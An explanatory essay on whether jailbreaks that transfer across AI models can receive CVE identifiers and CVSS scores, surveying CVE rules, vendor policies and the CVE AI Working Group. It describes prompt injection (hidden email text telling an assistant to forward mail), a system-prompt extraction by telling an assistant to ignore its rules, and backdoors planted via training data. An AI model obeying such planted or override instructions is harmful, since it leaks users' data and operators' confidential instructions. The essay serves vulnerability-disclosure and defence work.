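# Whether transferable jailbreaks fit CVE identifiers and severity scoring

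## CVE identifiers, severity scores and jailbreaks that work on many models

A transferable jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards of AI models from several companies with little or no change. Software security already has two common tools for describing flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifiers, or CVE IDs, give each flaw a public number, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates its severity from 0 to 10. Both were developed for defects in particular pieces of software. It is an open question whether either can describe a jailbreak, let alone one that works on many companies' products.

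The CVE program began in 1999. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes CVE as a dictionary of vulnerabilities in "specific code bases", and the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the principle of one record for each vulnerability. A jailbreak that works on many models fits neither idea well, because it is hard to say which code base it belongs to or how many vulnerabilities it counts as.

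### An ordinary flaw, from report to patch

React is a widely used library for building web pages, created by Meta. On 29 November 2025 a researcher, Lachlan Davidson, reported a flaw in it through Meta's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for such reports. The part of React that turns browser requests into function calls on the server decoded incoming data unsafely, so a stranger could run code on servers that used it. According to React (2025), Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw the next day and had a fix on 1 December. They spent two days testing and distributing the fix with hosting companies and other projects, then published it on 3 December with the identifier CVE-2025-55182 and a CVSS score of 10.0. Four versions of React were vulnerable, and anyone running one could move to a repaired version.

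Meta assigned the number itself. It is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, which for a supplier is usually its own products. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), Meta reserved the number on 8 August, almost four months before anyone reported the flaw. CNAs can reserve numbers in advance, and the digits don't describe the defect.

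Roots supervise groups of CNAs, and above the Roots are two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE, which answer to the program's board. The CVE Program lists Google, Red Hat, the Thales Group, Spain's INCIBE and Japan's JPCERT/CC as Roots under MITRE, and it has since added ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. This hierarchy matters when a supplier refuses to assign a number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root has another CNA assign the number, often a "CNA of last resort". When a supplier is not a CNA, MITRE prefers that the supplier request the number, but it will take a request from the finder if the claim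 is valid and the supplier is unwilling or can't be reached.

A CVE ID refers to a CVE record, in which the CNA must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose and link to at least one public reference. CNAs normally take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of flaw rather than particular flaws in particular products. The React flaw is an instance of CWE-502, the unsafe decoding of untrusted data, as are many other flaws with their own CVE IDs.

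Others then build on the record. The change log in NVD's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows that analysts at the US standards agency NIST added the CWE entry and a machine-readable list of affected products on 5 December. Organisations can match that list automatically against the software they run. The same day, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using and set a deadline of 26 December for dealing with it. On 9 December it brought the deadline forward to 12 December. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) repeated the number, type and score for Spanish readers. NVD does not do its extra work on every record. It now focuses on flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software the federal government uses and in software it classes as critical.

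Even this simple case raised the question of how many CVE IDs to assign. Next.js, a popular framework from the company Vercel, includes the vulnerable React code, and on 2 December GitHub, acting as a CNA, reserved a second number for it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-66478* (2025), GitHub rejected that number as a duplicate on 3 December, about two hours after Meta's record appeared, which left one CVE ID for the faulty code. But the rejected number stayed in use. Next.js' *CVE-2025-66478* used it to track the "downstream impact" on Next.js applications, and Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, gave both numbers, one for each product. Snyk, a security company, kept a separate Next.js entry with a note on the rejection. People who run Next.js need to know which versions of it are safe, and may not think of themselves as React users.

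### Naming a flaw and ranking it

A CVE ID lets two people be sure they mean the same flaw, and a CVSS score ranks that flaw so that a team with hundreds of open flaws can decide what to repair first. A formula calculates the score from the answers to eight fixed questions. For the flaw that Meta scored 10.0, an attacker could strike over the network without special conditions, an account or any action by a victim. The effects reached beyond the faulty component, and the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability was high for all three.

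People can agree on a flaw's CVE identifier while disagreeing about its severity. VulDB, another vulnerability database, gave the React flaw a base score of 7.3 and listed Meta's 10.0 beside it under the same CVE ID. The program's rules do not require a CNA to supply a score. The method for ranking flaws can also change without affecting their identifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a July 2026 commentary, describes how CISA replaced CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC as the basis for federal repair deadlines. The commentary criticises CVSS for measuring severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the vulnerable system is exposed.

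A jailbreak could deserve a CVE ID even if its CVSS score were meaningless, and it could deserve a severity score without being a vulnerability in the CVE sense. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for ranking jailbreaks, modeled on CVSS. Such a scale can rate a jailbreak that has no CVE ID.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and often run separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what those safeguards were meant to prevent. NIST (2025) classes it as a direct attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* uses a broader definition that includes changes to the model's internal weights. However, an attacker makes those changes to a copy of the model they control, and can't transfer them to another company's product as text.

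In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward the rest to an outside address. The employee is the victim. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that attackers can coerce into using its powers on their behalf.

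Prompt injections and jailbreaks can be distinguished fairly well by who attacks whom. In a prompt injection, an outsider uses the model against its user or operator. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the supplier's restrictions, and anyone harmed is usually a third party who never used the system. The stolen email looks like an ordinary security breach because confidential data has left the company, whereas a user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a drug hasn't taken anyone's data or disrupted a service. NIST reflects this difference by listing "misuse enablement" as a fourth aim of attackers, alongside the traditional three of breaking availability, integrity and privacy.

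Usage is looser than this. Simon Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", wrote that he kept seeing people use the term when they meant jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters in the model itself. By his test, a user who types into an application can be the injector, and NIST has a category for this, "direct prompt injection". Resilient Cyber treats jailbreaking as one technique within prompt injection. An attacker can also combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a web page for a model to read. Readers can therefore learn little about jailbreaks from a CVE record that mentions "prompt injection" unless they know who the attacker was and what they got.

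### Universal and transferable

People also often confuse "universal" with "transferable". NIST calls an attack universal if it works across a range of separate queries, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A trick that gets one company's model to answer almost any forbidden question, but fails on all other models, is universal without being transferable. If a wording gets a dozen models to answer only one particular question, it is transferable but not universal. Some attacks are both, such as those in the well-known 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which helps explain the confusion.

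AI companies mostly use "universal" to describe the range of requests a jailbreak unlocks. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* quotes Anthropic describing the evidence as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". This describes how much the technique unlocked and leaves open whether the same prompts would have beaten another company's safeguards. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass, but this doesn't show that the jailbreak transfers, because a model that doesn't refuse has no safeguard to defeat.

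Jailbreaks transfer between companies' models because the safeguards have similar weak points. NIST notes that restrictions differ from model to model, but the techniques for getting round them are often the same. It gives two reasons why jailbreaks succeed. Safety training can conflict with a model's training to follow instructions, and it can cover a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand. Neither reason depends on one company's code. Attackers can also search for a working input on a model with public weights, which they can inspect in full, and then try it on closed models that they can reach only through a paid service.

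### The same text against five chatbots

Suppose a researcher finds a text that defeats the safeguards of five companies' chatbots. Does that count as one flaw, five or none under CVE's definition?

The argument for one ID is that there is a single discovery, a single text and perhaps a single underlying cause. React and Next.js shared a CVE ID even though different companies maintain them, but Next.js contained React's code, and the five chatbots in the example need not share any code. The argument for five IDs is that each company trained its own model and runs its own filters, so each can block the text while the other four do nothing. The CVE program's main test for counting, whether one flaw is "independently fixable" without the other, also seems to support five. That would produce five nearly identical records, and a sixth if the text worked on another model.

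Those who answer "none" can point out that no line of code is wrong. Training only made refusal likely, and a company that blocks this text may find that a paraphrase still works. But each company set a restriction and a user got past it, which in most software would be enough to call it a security problem.

Different users want different things from an identifier. Defenders, here the organisations that build these chatbots into their own products and workplaces, want to know whether they are exposed, which version is safe and how urgently they need to act. Those needs favour a separate entry for each product, as with Next.js. Hosted models are harder to fit into this approach because the supplier changes them on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. Urgency also depends on how the model is used. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbreak of a customer-service bot with the same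 jailbreak of a model that has autonomous access to a company's production systems.

Suppliers have reasons to be cautious about CVE IDs for jailbreaks. A CVE ID requires public disclosure of the flaw, and React's maintainers were able to do that while withholding the technical details until the fix had spread. With a jailbreak, the text is most of the attack, so a supplier can safely describe less. A supplier may also doubt the value of a growing public list of failures that it never expects to eliminate. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. When policies addressed particular AI flaws, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking 27%. Still, a shared name would help even a reluctant supplier, because different security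 teams could tell that their reports concern the same text.

An identifier gives researchers a lasting reference, credit and some leverage over a company that does not reply. They would probably prefer one identifier per discovery and one place to report it. At present they may have to fill in five forms, or may have nowhere to send the report. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendors had no disclosure channel. They also recount that Boucher and colleagues had earlier told the makers of several commercial language systems that all the systems were vulnerable to the same trick with invisible text encoding. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

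## Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the CVE rules

A jailbreak that exposes confidential data can count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's current operational rules (version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026). A jailbreak that only gets a model to write forbidden text probably doesn't, though a CNA could reasonably decide otherwise. Only one rule mentions AI and none mentions jailbreaks, so much of the argument relies on analogies with imperfect detection tools, physical tampering and outdated encryption.

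Most of the relevant rules are recommendations. The CVE Program uses "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for what it leaves to a CNA's discretion. A CNA that wrongly assigns a CVE ID to a jailbreak, or wrongly declines to, will usually have departed from a "SHOULD" rule.

### Harm to a system and violation of a policy

The CVE program's glossary defines a vulnerability in two parts, joined by a semicolon. One part covers a product weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The other covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The glossary doesn't specify whether a flaw must meet both parts or only one, and the answer strongly affects whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

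If a vulnerability must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, the earlier example of a user getting a drug recipe from a chatbot does not qualify. The recipe doesn't affect confidentiality or availability. It could be called an integrity failure because the supplier didn't intend the output, but by that standard every wrong answer would be one too, and the CVE list would have to include ordinary chatbot mistakes. NIST also lists misuse as a separate aim of attackers, which supports not counting the recipe as an integrity failure.

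Rule 4.1.2 suggests that it isn't essential. The rule recommends against counting something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, and its examples of security impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and "another violation of security policy". If violating a security policy is itself a security impact, the two parts of the definition are alternatives, and the drug recipe could qualify under the part about policy. Whether it does would then depend on the meaning of "security policy", which the rules don't define.

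Jailbreaks with a more conventional effect are easier to classify. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists CVE-2026-126767, published on 11 November 2026, for OpsTree REMS. A logged-in user can obtain the system prompt, the hidden instructions that govern the product's chat assistant, by telling the assistant to ignore its rules. As in the drug example, the attacker is the system's own user and the method is a typed request, but here the assistant reveals confidential information. Similarly, a user who persuades an AI agent to open files that the user has no right to read has gained access in the ordinary sense.

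### Safeguards that nobody expects to be perfect

Rule 4.1.6 is the most serious obstacle to counting the drug recipe as a vulnerability. It recommends that CNAs not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Antivirus scanners are the obvious example, because buyers know they miss some malware and a CVE ID for every miss would swamp the list. The filters that AI companies run on their models' inputs and outputs are similar, because they estimate whether a text is harmful and sometimes misclassify it.

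Refusal training fits the rule less neatly. "Exploit mitigation" usually means a measure that makes some other software flaw harder to exploit, and refusal training doesn't do that. A scanner is also rarely the only defence. If malware gets past it, the operating system's permissions may still limit the damage, whereas the drug example has no defence beyond the safeguards. But a spam filter may also be the only defence, and hardly anyone would want a CVE ID for each spam message it missed. A CNA can read "detection" broadly enough to cover a model recognising a forbidden request, and that is probably the more natural reading.

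The 2026 revision changed the rule's exceptions. The equivalent rule in the CVE Program's previous rules, in force from May 2025, was 4.1.7, which covered only "detection bypass attacks". Its example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". The current examples are a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in an implementation of the technique. The program describes the change as a clarification in its revision history.

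The change matters for jailbreaks. Suppose a supplier announces that its filter detects requests for nerve agents, and a researcher finds such a request that the filter lets through. Under the old wording, the researcher could cite the announcement and the failure as evidence of a vulnerability. The researcher can still make that argument, because both versions introduce their exceptions with "for example", and rule 4.4 still lists violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters on which CNAs must use judgment. But the new wording drops the one example that described the case almost exactly. It also adds exploit mitigation, which makes it harder to argue that refusal training falls outside the rule because it isn't detection.

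A transferable jailbreak is hard to fit into the new exceptions. A specific vulnerability in an implementation might be a programming error that switches a filter off for some customers, but an attack that works on five companies' separately built products is unlikely to depend on an error in one of them. The attack might show that the safeguards are "fundamentally ineffective", especially if it works almost every time. However, someone else could cite the same result as proof that such safeguards are inherently imperfect, which is the reason for excluding it, and the rule sets no threshold between the two. The "fundamentally ineffective" exception looks hard to meet, because safeguards that stop most people who ask plainly for a drug recipe have some effect, even if one text beats them all.

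### Changing attitudes and doubtful cases

Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities and vulnerability types as society and technology change. The program's examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made insecure and unencrypted protocols that people once tolerated. A CNA could argue that attitudes to jailbreaks are changing too. In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on two Anthropic models, which suggests that it saw the reported bypass as a security matter.

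The analogy is limited because weak cryptography and unencrypted traffic threaten the secrecy or authenticity of data, which security specialists have always cared about. The change was in how easily attackers could exploit them or how much risk people would accept. To count the drug recipe, a CNA would have to recognise a new kind of harm. The rule's mention of new types of vulnerability leaves room for that, but the word "MAY" makes it optional.

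Under Rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not treat the type of technology as the "sole basis for determining assignment", and the program's examples include cloud services, AI and machine learning. A CNA therefore can't reject a jailbreak merely because the product is a language model. It can still reject one for other reasons, such as seeing no security impact or considering the safeguard inherently imperfect.

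Suppliers' inability to fully repair their models also matters little under the rules. Rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning CVE IDs whether or not a fix exists. Under Rule 4.2.8, if a fix is incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep using the existing ID. The situation is similar when a supplier blocks one wording of a jailbreak but a paraphrase still works.

The best support for treating jailbreaks as vulnerabilities comes from rule 4.4.3. If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still can't reach a clear decision, it should "err on the side of assignment", so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. The arguments above show that a CNA could honestly be undecided. If a consensus about such an issue develops, rule 4.4.4 requires the CVE Program to consider changing its rules. But rule 4.4.3 applies only to a CNA that is in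 doubt, and some suppliers have already decided whether jailbreaks count.

### NVIDIA's two questions

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on NVIDIA's developer site, argues against giving CVE IDs to models. NVIDIA would ask two questions about any proposed ID. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function, turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, or is an instance of a kind of attack that works on all models.

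NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. In its view, a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", and the failure lies in the surrounding application, which didn't detect or limit hostile queries. It compares this to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends queries through a badly written application to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database processes every query correctly, so the flaw is in the application that exposed it.

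The comparison works well for an application that gives a model access to private email and then lets strangers' messages steer it. It works less well for jailbreaks, because database makers don't usually promise that their products will refuse harmful queries from authorized users, whereas AI companies train models to do that. A jailbroken model is working as trained only in the sense that faulty software works as written, like the React code that ran strangers' commands. NVIDIA's question is about the model's *intended* function, and the supplier intends the model to refuse some requests.

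The case for giving a transferable jailbreak a CVE ID is weakest on the question of uniqueness. NVIDIA has a practical point, since people can't act on an ID that means only that models are open to jailbreaking. But the CVE rules don't require a flaw to be unique to one product, and they include instructions for counting flaws that affect several. A particular jailbreak text is also much narrower than jailbreaking in general. React's flaw belonged to a familiar class and still got its own ID, because people could tell which versions had it. If a text worked on one version of a model and not on the next, customers could learn from a record which version to use.

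NVIDIA also summarises the CVE definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This summary leaves out the part about security policy, and whether the drug recipe counts as a vulnerability depends on that part.

Even if NVIDIA is right about models, a chatbot could still receive a CVE ID. NVIDIA mostly argues about which component an ID should name, and says that any ID, where appropriate, should go to the application layer. In a hosted chatbot, the same company often supplies the model, the filters and the application, and the flaw would be the application's failure to detect hostile queries. The main objection to an ID would then be Rule 4.1.6, because the flaw is imperfect detection.

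NVIDIA makes one exception for models themselves. If an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with training data, the damage is in a specific file of model weights that people can identify and track. NVIDIA accepts that this may justify a CVE ID, though it often prefers to handle such cases by checking where models and data come from. The exception does not cover a jailbreak that needs no tampering.

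### OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products. Its assignment policy, published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), covers only technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, along with hallucinations and policy bypasses, as matters of model "behavior or content", and asks people to report them through other channels.

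OpenAI calls these problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. The label probably doesn't count as such a determination, since OpenAI uses it in the same sentence where it rules them out.

The exclusion seems compatible with rule 4.2.3. OpenAI accepts reports about its AI products and sorts them by their effects, so the exclusion isn't based only on the type of technology. But a jailbreak that extracted another customer's data would be both a policy bypass and a breach of confidentiality. Under rule 3.2.6.4, a CNA's disclosure policy must not prevent it from following the program's rules, so OpenAI would have to judge that case by its effect on data. It presumably would, but its policy doesn't explain how to handle a report that fits both categories.

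OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software it distributes, not to server-side issues, which it can repair on its own machines. Even if OpenAI accepted jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, this practice would leave most jailbreaks of its hosted chatbot without an ID. OpenAI also rules out IDs for "defense-in-depth" fixes, which improve extra layers of protection, and a change to a filter around a model could easily count as one.

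The CVE program allows identifiers for flaws in hosted services. It requires an "exclusively-hosted-service" tag on records for products that exist only as hosted services, and rule 4.2.3 lists cloud technology alongside AI. OpenAI can reply that its criterion is whether customers need to act. The rules do recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning an identifier when other people must act or assess their risk. But they also recommend this when a flaw could cause significant harm, even if the supplier makes the repair itself.

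In December, the CVE Board (2024) discussed Google's plan for "No Action CVEs", which record cloud flaws that require no action from customers. Google modelled the plan on a Microsoft initiative from June of that year. OpenAI's restriction is therefore a choice the rules allow, and another supplier could give an ID to a similar flaw on its own servers.

### Usage policies and product claims

The case for counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities starts from the part of the definition about security policy. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models and build safeguards to enforce some of those prohibitions. A jailbreak lets a user violate the policy despite the safeguards. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "policy bypasses", which fits the definition rather well.

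But not every usage policy is a security policy. Suppose a social network bars children under 13 and asks new users for their date of birth. A child who enters a false date breaks a published policy and gets past a technical check, but few people would call this a cybersecurity vulnerability. The program's description of its subject as "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities" would also exclude it. If any breach of a supplier's terms counted, the CVE list would fill up with ordinary misbehaviour.

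The argument is stronger for restrictions that a supplier adopted for security reasons and enforces by technical means, so a ban on writing malware is a better candidate than a ban on explicit fiction. On this view, whether a jailbreak counts depends on what it gets the model to produce. A CNA would therefore have to examine the outputs as well as the technique. A universal jailbreak could qualify because some of its outputs matter to security, but one that produced only explicit fiction would not. The drug recipe is a borderline case because it endangers people but not computers, and I would need a broad definition of security to include it.

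A jailbreak might also count as a vulnerability because of what the supplier claims about its product. The rules recommend against counting physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless a "specific security feature, supported claim, or policy" defends the product against them. If a phone erases its data after several failed logins and someone finds a way around that feature, the program recommends counting it. The attack is in scope because the supplier chose to offer the protection. By analogy, a company that sells its safeguards as a barrier against dangerous requests has claimed a protection that a jailbreak bypasses.

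One weakness of the analogy is that the exception for claims belongs to the rule on physical attacks. In the same revision that kept this exception, the program removed the corresponding example from its rule on detection. That looks like a deliberate decision to give claims less weight when the protection is imperfect detection. The analogy would also make the result depend on how a supplier words its promises. A company could avoid CVE IDs by advertising that its filter *reduces* harmful answers rather than that it *blocks* them.

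The claim argument is most convincing when other businesses rely on the protection. Suppose a supplier sells a separate filter to companies that build their own chatbots, and says it blocks a defined set of requests. If the filter reliably fails to block one of them, those companies need to reassess their risk, which is one of the CVE program's reasons for assigning an ID. No company needs to do so when a member of the public gets a drug recipe from the supplier's own chatbot.

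### After a supplier refuses

If a supplier turns down a report of a jailbreak that is already public, rule 4.2.1.2 passes the decision to a Root. The rule also covers a CNA that "preemptively documents that it will not assign". OpenAI's policy appears to do this, so a Root would have to decide whether a published jailbreak of an OpenAI product was a vulnerability, without waiting for OpenAI to turn down the report.

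If the Root finds no vulnerability, the researcher can still dispute the decision. Unlike a supplier, a Root has no product at stake, so it may give more weight to the recommendation to assign a CVE ID in doubtful cases.

As written, the rule requires the Root to have another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. But in January the CVE Board (2026) heard that the 72 hours should begin only once someone has determined that a vulnerability exists, which could give a Root weeks to consider a hard case. The program's August revision lists no change to the rule, so the text still doesn't quite match what the Board heard.

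The same meeting discussed a case in which a supplier had lost such a dispute. The minutes don't name the parties or indicate that the flaw involved AI. The supplier, itself a CNA, did not at first regard the reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA took the researcher's case to MITRE, acting as a Top-Level Root, and eventually published the record itself. Board members acknowledged that deciding what counts as a vulnerability can be difficult when the guidance doesn't clearly cover a case, and it doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks.

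Researchers have a weaker position if they keep a jailbreak private. When a CNA decides that an undisclosed issue isn't a vulnerability, rule 4.2.1.3 directs the person who requested the ID to the program's dispute process, and no Root is automatically required to decide. This gives researchers some reason to publish first. Publishing an ordinary flaw can be risky, and publishing a jailbreak may mean releasing the attack itself. A researcher could describe the jailbreak without including its text, but a CVE record should contain enough detail to distinguish the flaw from similar ones, and two jailbreaks may differ in little except their wording.

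A transferable jailbreak requires several of these decisions, because one supplier's acceptance doesn't oblige the others to find a vulnerability in their own products. Suppliers may also fall under different Roots. The rules let Roots give their CNAs additional guidance to adapt the program to different industries, legal systems and cultures, so two Roots could reach different conclusions about the same text.

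AI companies can't freely assign CVE IDs to jailbreaks of one another's models either. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies act as CNAs for flaws they discover in other people's software. The program designed it for the large number of software flaws that AI systems now find. Participants may not assign an ID to a flaw in a product whose supplier is already a CNA. If the supplier isn't one, they can assign an ID after 72 hours, as long as no other CNA has done so. A company that found a jailbreak affecting both its own model and an OpenAI model could decide whether to assign an ID for its own model, but would have to leave the decision about the other model to OpenAI or a Root.

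### The AI Working Group and its playbook

The CVE program has been trying to write guidance on AI since 2024, when a few extra meetings after a conference turned into a regular group before the program's board had voted to create one. In August the CVE Board (2024) asked for a charter and heard what the group was working on. Flaws in AI tools seemed straightforward, but the group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, whether it mattered that a customer had used a model for something it wasn't trained to do, and how to record versions of services that change daily or more often.

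Those questions are related to jailbreaks but don't address them. A jailbroken answer is unwanted output, but it differs from a bad answer to an honest question because an attacker deliberately produced it. The problem of versions applies directly, because a jailbreak that works in the morning may fail after an update that afternoon.

By December 2024 the group had about 30 members and had prepared a survey on what was "CVE-able" in AI. One CVE Board member warned that outside organisations might define the scope if the program didn't hurry. The survey asked the group's members, who had volunteered to work on the question, for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. In January the CVE Board (2025) learned that the results were "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still sorting out terms, such as the difference between a model and a system.

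A blog post followed on 18 February. The group was also working with its CWE counterpart on grey areas (CVE Board, 2025). By late May, a draft of the guidance was circulating for comment, and the group planned tags to mark AI-related records (CVE Board, 2025).

On 1 October the CVE Board (2025) received an update on a draft "playbook" meant to clarify, for organisations that release products containing AI, when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs. The minutes list prompt injection and model deserialization bugs (in which loading a model file can run an attacker's code) as subjects, but don't mention jailbreaks. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Board members asked for precise guidance on the difference between a vulnerability, a weakness and an exploit, and discussed whether to publish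 the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

It is unclear whether they ever published the playbook. The rules that took effect in August 2026 don't include it in their list of companion documents, and their revision history lists no changes made specifically for AI. In July the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI and vulnerabilities, for which more than 700 people registered, but it was about the large number of flaws that AI tools were finding in ordinary software. The notes don't mention the playbook or jailbreaks. A few participants listed "prompt attacks" among new risks, and many complained about the work of sorting real vulnerabilities from weak reports.

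*No CVE, no problem?*, a post by Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran, summarizes the group's early conclusions about prompt injection. Cases that amounted to bypassing detection would generally not get CVE IDs. Cases that produced a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, could get them. If the same distinction applied to jailbreaks, the drug recipe would not get an ID, but a jailbreak that revealed private data could. This agrees with the most natural reading of the current rules, though the post is a vendor's second-hand summary of provisional views.

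### Attempts to settle it in Congress

In 2024, US Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have had NIST update the National Vulnerability Database and CISA update the CVE program to cover AI vulnerabilities. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A later proposal, amendment 812 to the annual defence bill (H.R. 8800), dealt with the CVE program itself. On 29 June 2026 the House Rules Committee included it among the amendments to be debated, but the House rejected the committee's terms for the debate the next day. Members therefore never debated or voted on the amendments, according to runZero, a security company. Even a law that put AI vulnerabilities firmly within the program's remit would leave CNAs to decide whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, unless it also changed the definition.

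## One identifier or one per product

A CNA that accepts a transferable jailbreak as a vulnerability still has to decide how many CVE IDs to assign. The rules mostly support one ID for each separately trained model, shared by copies of that model. They are much less clear about apps built on a model. A single ID for everything the jailbreak works on would be hard to justify, although a well-known web flaw got one in fairly similar circumstances.

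### Separate fixes and shared code

Under rule 4.2.11 of the CVE Program's current rules, CNAs should assign different CVE IDs to different vulnerabilities that are "Independently Fixable". According to the *CVE Counting Rules*, an older version from 2018, two bugs are independently fixable if a supplier could write a code fix for one without fixing the other. They still count as two vulnerabilities if the supplier fixes both in the same update.

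CVE analysts used to group flaws by type. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the Department of Homeland Security, proposed dropping types because the security community couldn't agree on how to define them. HSSEDI expected the new test to cut the time needed to assign an ID by about 10%.

The table below sets out the further rules on counting, most of which cover flaws that appear in several products.

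| Situation | CVE IDs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The CNA can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable | Should assign one | 4.2.12 |
| Products share the vulnerable code | Must not assign more than one | 4.2.13 |
| Products have the same flaw but don't share the code, or the CNA can't tell | Should assign different IDs | 4.2.13 |
| Products use another product's functionality or specification, and a secure way of using it exists | Must assign one to each known vulnerable implementation | 4.2.14 |
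| The same, but no secure way exists | Must assign one | 4.2.14 |
| The same, but the CNA can't tell whether a secure way exists | Should assign one to each known vulnerable implementation | 4.2.14 |
| Two vulnerabilities depend on each other completely | Must assign one | 4.2.15 |

A CNA should therefore assign one ID if it doesn't know whether two flaws are independently fixable, but several if it doesn't know whether products share code or whether a secure way exists. HSSEDI proposed the defaults for fixability and shared code in 2016, and each spared analysts further research. It estimated that analysts would miss about six cases of shared code a year as a result.

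When a jailbreak works on chatbots from different companies, each company can block the text on its own, so there should rarely be much doubt that the flaw can be fixed separately in each product. A paraphrase may still get through, but the test is only whether fixing one product would leave the flaw in the others.

The doubt is more serious when two different jailbreaks work on the same model. The supplier may not know whether training the model to refuse one will also stop the other until it tries. While this is unclear, Rule 4.2.12 favours one ID for both. A single jailbreak can also depend on two failures, such as when refusal training and an output filter both miss the text. Rule 4.1.10 recommends treating interdependent conditions like these as one vulnerability.

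### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset and httpoxy

HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange data, lets a browser make many requests over one connection and cancel any of them. In 2023, attackers overloaded servers by making requests and quickly cancelling them, a technique known as Rapid Reset. MITRE's *CVE-2023-44487* (2023) describes this as a flaw in the protocol and covers it with one ID. MITRE entered "n/a" as the affected product, and CISA later added version 2.0 of HTTP itself. The record links to dozens of fixes by different suppliers and to notices that two products, HAProxy and hyper, were unaffected.

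Some developers disagreed that the protocol was to blame. On the HTTP working group's mailing list, Willy Tarreau called the issue "more a matter of implementation choices" (quoted in Eissing, 2023). Eissing replied that Apache's web server already allowed fewer active requests from clients that kept cancelling early. If a server can follow the protocol safely, the current rule 4.2.14 would require a separate ID for each known vulnerable implementation. The CVE program doesn't apply rule changes to old assignments, so the single ID remains.

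The shared ID didn't remain the only one. GCVE lists CVE-2023-39325 for the effect of Rapid Reset on the Go programming language's web software. Coopersmith (2023) reported on a security mailing list that Apache had also published a fix for a related problem under a separate ID. Red Hat's entry for that ID, *CVE-2023-45802 mod_http2* (Hazlett, 2023), describes the problem as an incomplete fix of Rapid Reset. Anyone who searched only for the shared ID could have missed these fixes.

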